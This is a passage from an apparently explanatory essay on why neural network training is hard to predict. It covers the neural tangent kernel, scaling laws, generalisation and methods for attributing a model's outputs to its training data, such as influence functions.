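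The second property is feedback. The update to each weight depends on the gradient, which depends on all the current weights, and the update then changes the next gradient. Because of this loop, researchers rarely have a formula for how the weights of a realistic network will develop. They have to run experiments and generalise from the results, with the usual risks of statistical inference. Even the small exclusive-or network has this loop, but more weights mean more connections in it.

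The third property is sensitivity to the training data, including its order. In a 2009 experiment, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues trained a network to recognise shapes, first on squares, circles and equilateral triangles, and then on more varied rectangles, ellipses and triangles. How well it did on new images depended on when they made the switch. Sometimes experts can't see the relevant difference in the data. Stein and Raidl mention a case in which an invisible change to one training image reversed a model's predictions for 16 of 30 test images.

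They conclude that learning opacity isn't due to lack of access or to the limits of human thinking, and that some of it may be irreducible. *The Opacity of Descent* similarly argues that researchers can understand what kind of solution training has found only after it has found it. This seems right as a description of current practice, but it is too early to call the opacity irreducible, because researchers can predict the training of one kind of infinitely large network very well.

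### How size can make training easier to analyse

A small training step to reduce the error on one example also changes the network's outputs for other examples. The neural tangent kernel is a function that gives the size of this effect for every pair of examples. In an ordinary network, the kernel changes as the weights change, and this feedback makes training hard to analyse. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) proved in *Neural Tangent Kernel* that the kernel stays constant during training in the limit where the hidden layers become infinitely wide. In a very wide layer, so many units contribute to a change in the output that each has to change only a little.

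With a constant kernel and a squared-error loss, training follows a linear differential equation that we can solve in advance. Suppose there are two training examples with errors e1 and e2, and each example affects its own error twice as strongly as the other's:

- rate of change of e1 = −2e1 − e2
- rate of change of e2 = −e1 − 2e2

Adding the two equations shows that the average error shrinks in proportion to e^(−3t), where t is the training time. Subtracting them shows that the difference between the errors shrinks in proportion to e^(−t). If the errors start at 3 and 1, then at time t they are 2e^(−3t) + e^(−t) and 2e^(−3t) − e^(−t), so at t = 1 they are 0.47 and −0.27. We can find this without following any weights. We can also see the general pattern, in which the network first corrects the error the two examples share and then the difference between them. This is the kind of pragmatic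 understanding that Stein and Raidl find missing in ordinary training.

Very wide networks come close to this limit in some experiments. Jacot and colleagues observed this in networks trained on handwritten digits. Kwok and colleagues found that a wider, shallower network was less sensitive to small changes at the start of training than a narrow, deep one. They tentatively suggest that this is because the wider network is closer to the infinite-width limit. The two networks had similar parameter counts, so the difference came from their shape rather than their size. The wider network was still unstable at the start of training.

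The theorem covers fully connected networks that learn from a fixed dataset by gradient descent in infinitely small steps. It doesn't directly describe a transformer that learns from one small batch after another. Jacot and colleagues also point out that each hidden unit's activity changes less during training as the width grows, although the small changes together still matter. In the limit, a unit that responds to nothing in particular at the start will therefore not become a detector for whiskers. The forum post *deep neural networks are not opaque* summarises a book on deep learning theory, according to which a network needs a large but finite width to learn useful representations of its data.

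One reader of the post objected that such a theory doesn't help with a particular trained model. If GPT-3 outputs that Geneva is the capital of Switzerland, we can't use the theory to determine whether the model has stored the wrong answer or is giving it for some other reason. The author conceded that the reader might be right. The size of the training set also matters, because the kernel needs an entry for every pair of examples. The usual training set of handwritten digits has 60,000 images, so its kernel has 3.6 billion entries.

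Researchers can also estimate a large language model's loss before training it, by fitting a curve to the losses of much smaller models. Kaplan and colleagues found that making a model ten times as large reduces its loss by about 16%, provided it has enough data. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, report that developers use these curves, called scaling laws, to plan training runs and notice problems early.

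But the loss is an average over huge amounts of text, and a smooth average can hide sudden improvements in particular skills. Biderman and colleagues think researchers can't yet predict most capabilities and biases the way they predict loss. They also warn that someone can fit a curve to past runs without knowing what drives it. Researchers can use a scaling law to predict roughly how good a model will be, but not how its data will produce any particular parameter or ability.

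Size makes it harder to explain why a trained network does well on new data. Classical learning theory guarantees that a model will do about as well on new data as on its training data if the model is simple enough for the amount of data. For neural networks, the relevant measure of simplicity depends on the number of weights. *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) explains that modern networks are so large that the guarantee becomes empty, yet they often do well on new data even when they fit their training data perfectly. Many researchers suggest that training favours simple solutions, but no theorem connects the kinds of simplicity they have in mind with success on new data. Replaying a training run wouldn't settle this, because it would only show again that the network succeeds.

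### Tracing outputs to the training data

A narrower question about training is which examples are responsible for a given output. The most direct way to find out is to leave out an example and train again. If the perceptron was trained on its patients in the order A, B, C, leaving out A changes the weights from 1 and 3 to 3 and 1, while leaving out B changes nothing. If the order was B, A, C, leaving out B changes the weights and leaving out A does not. An example's contribution can therefore mean its effect in the actual run or its average effect over runs with the data shuffled. Biderman and colleagues complain that researchers often confuse the two.

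Nobody can retrain a large language model once for every document, so researchers estimate the result from the finished model. The best-known estimates, influence functions, combine the gradient of the loss on the training example, the gradient of the loss on the output in question, and the curvature of the loss, which describes how the gradients change with the parameters. The curvature is a table with a row and a column for every parameter. For GPT-2 small, it has about 15 quadrillion entries, so size is a serious obstacle to computing these estimates.

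Some researchers simplify the calculation by approximating the curvature or ignoring it. In *dattri-LLM*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) took such shortcuts and ran several attribution methods on models with 110 billion parameters, using only four graphics chips. Madsen and colleagues considered the calculation intractable for Guide Labs' models and instead searched for training passages that resemble the output. Such a passage may be useful to a reader, but its resemblance to the output doesn't prove that it affected the model.

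The accuracy of the estimates is much less clear. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested them in *Under the Influence* by controlling what the models learned. They trained one model on a full collection of text and another on the same collection with certain sentences removed, such as all those that connect Warsaw with being the capital of Poland. If only the first model got the fact right, it must have learned the fact from the removed sentences, so a good method should rank those sentences highly. Across models trained on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens, the highest-ranked examples were relevant on average, but often didn't contain the fact or grammatical pattern being tested.

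The method may still have worked, since a model might learn about a capital partly from sentences about other capitals. But influence functions rest on assumptions that neural networks usually violate, such as that training has reached a true minimum of the loss. Laura Ruis and colleagues found in 2025 that, in larger models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, documents supporting a fact were among the 500 most influential in only 30–55% of cases.

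*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) notes that a simple search for documents that share words with the output beats gradient-based attribution methods on some benchmarks and loses to them on others. Attribution did better than simpler methods on the benchmark *DATE-LM* (2025), which put false facts into the training data, for example by replacing Italy with Canada, and traced the model's false answers back to them. After the ten examples that attribution ranked highest for each subject were removed and the model was retrained, it repeated the false facts less often than when simpler methods chose the examples to remove.

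Other methods follow the parameters through training instead of looking only at the final model. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) argue in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* that the path of training contains information the last checkpoint has lost, which would be a reason to follow it. But these methods have errors of their own. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (2026) finds that the method's inherent error depends on the size of the training steps and on how much of the run it has to cover. Commercial models also go through several stages of training with different data and goals, which, according to *DebugLM* (2026), makes the usual estimates unstable.

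In one of the more successful attempts, described by Matlin and colleagues, Zachary Coalson and colleagues traced toxic language in a model with 160 million parameters to its training data. Removing the 10% of documents with the most influence on toxicity reduced it by at most 10%. Removing half of all documents reduced it by 33% but made the model noticeably worse at predicting text. The researchers realised that scores for whole documents did not distinguish toxic passages from common words and odd tokens in harmless text. They then scored single tokens and penalised the model during training for about 2% of them. This reduced toxicity by a factor of 4 to 10, and tokens chosen with the small model also worked for models with up to a billion parameters. All the models learned from the same collection of text, so the experiment doesn't show whether the method would find the right tokens in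 a new one.
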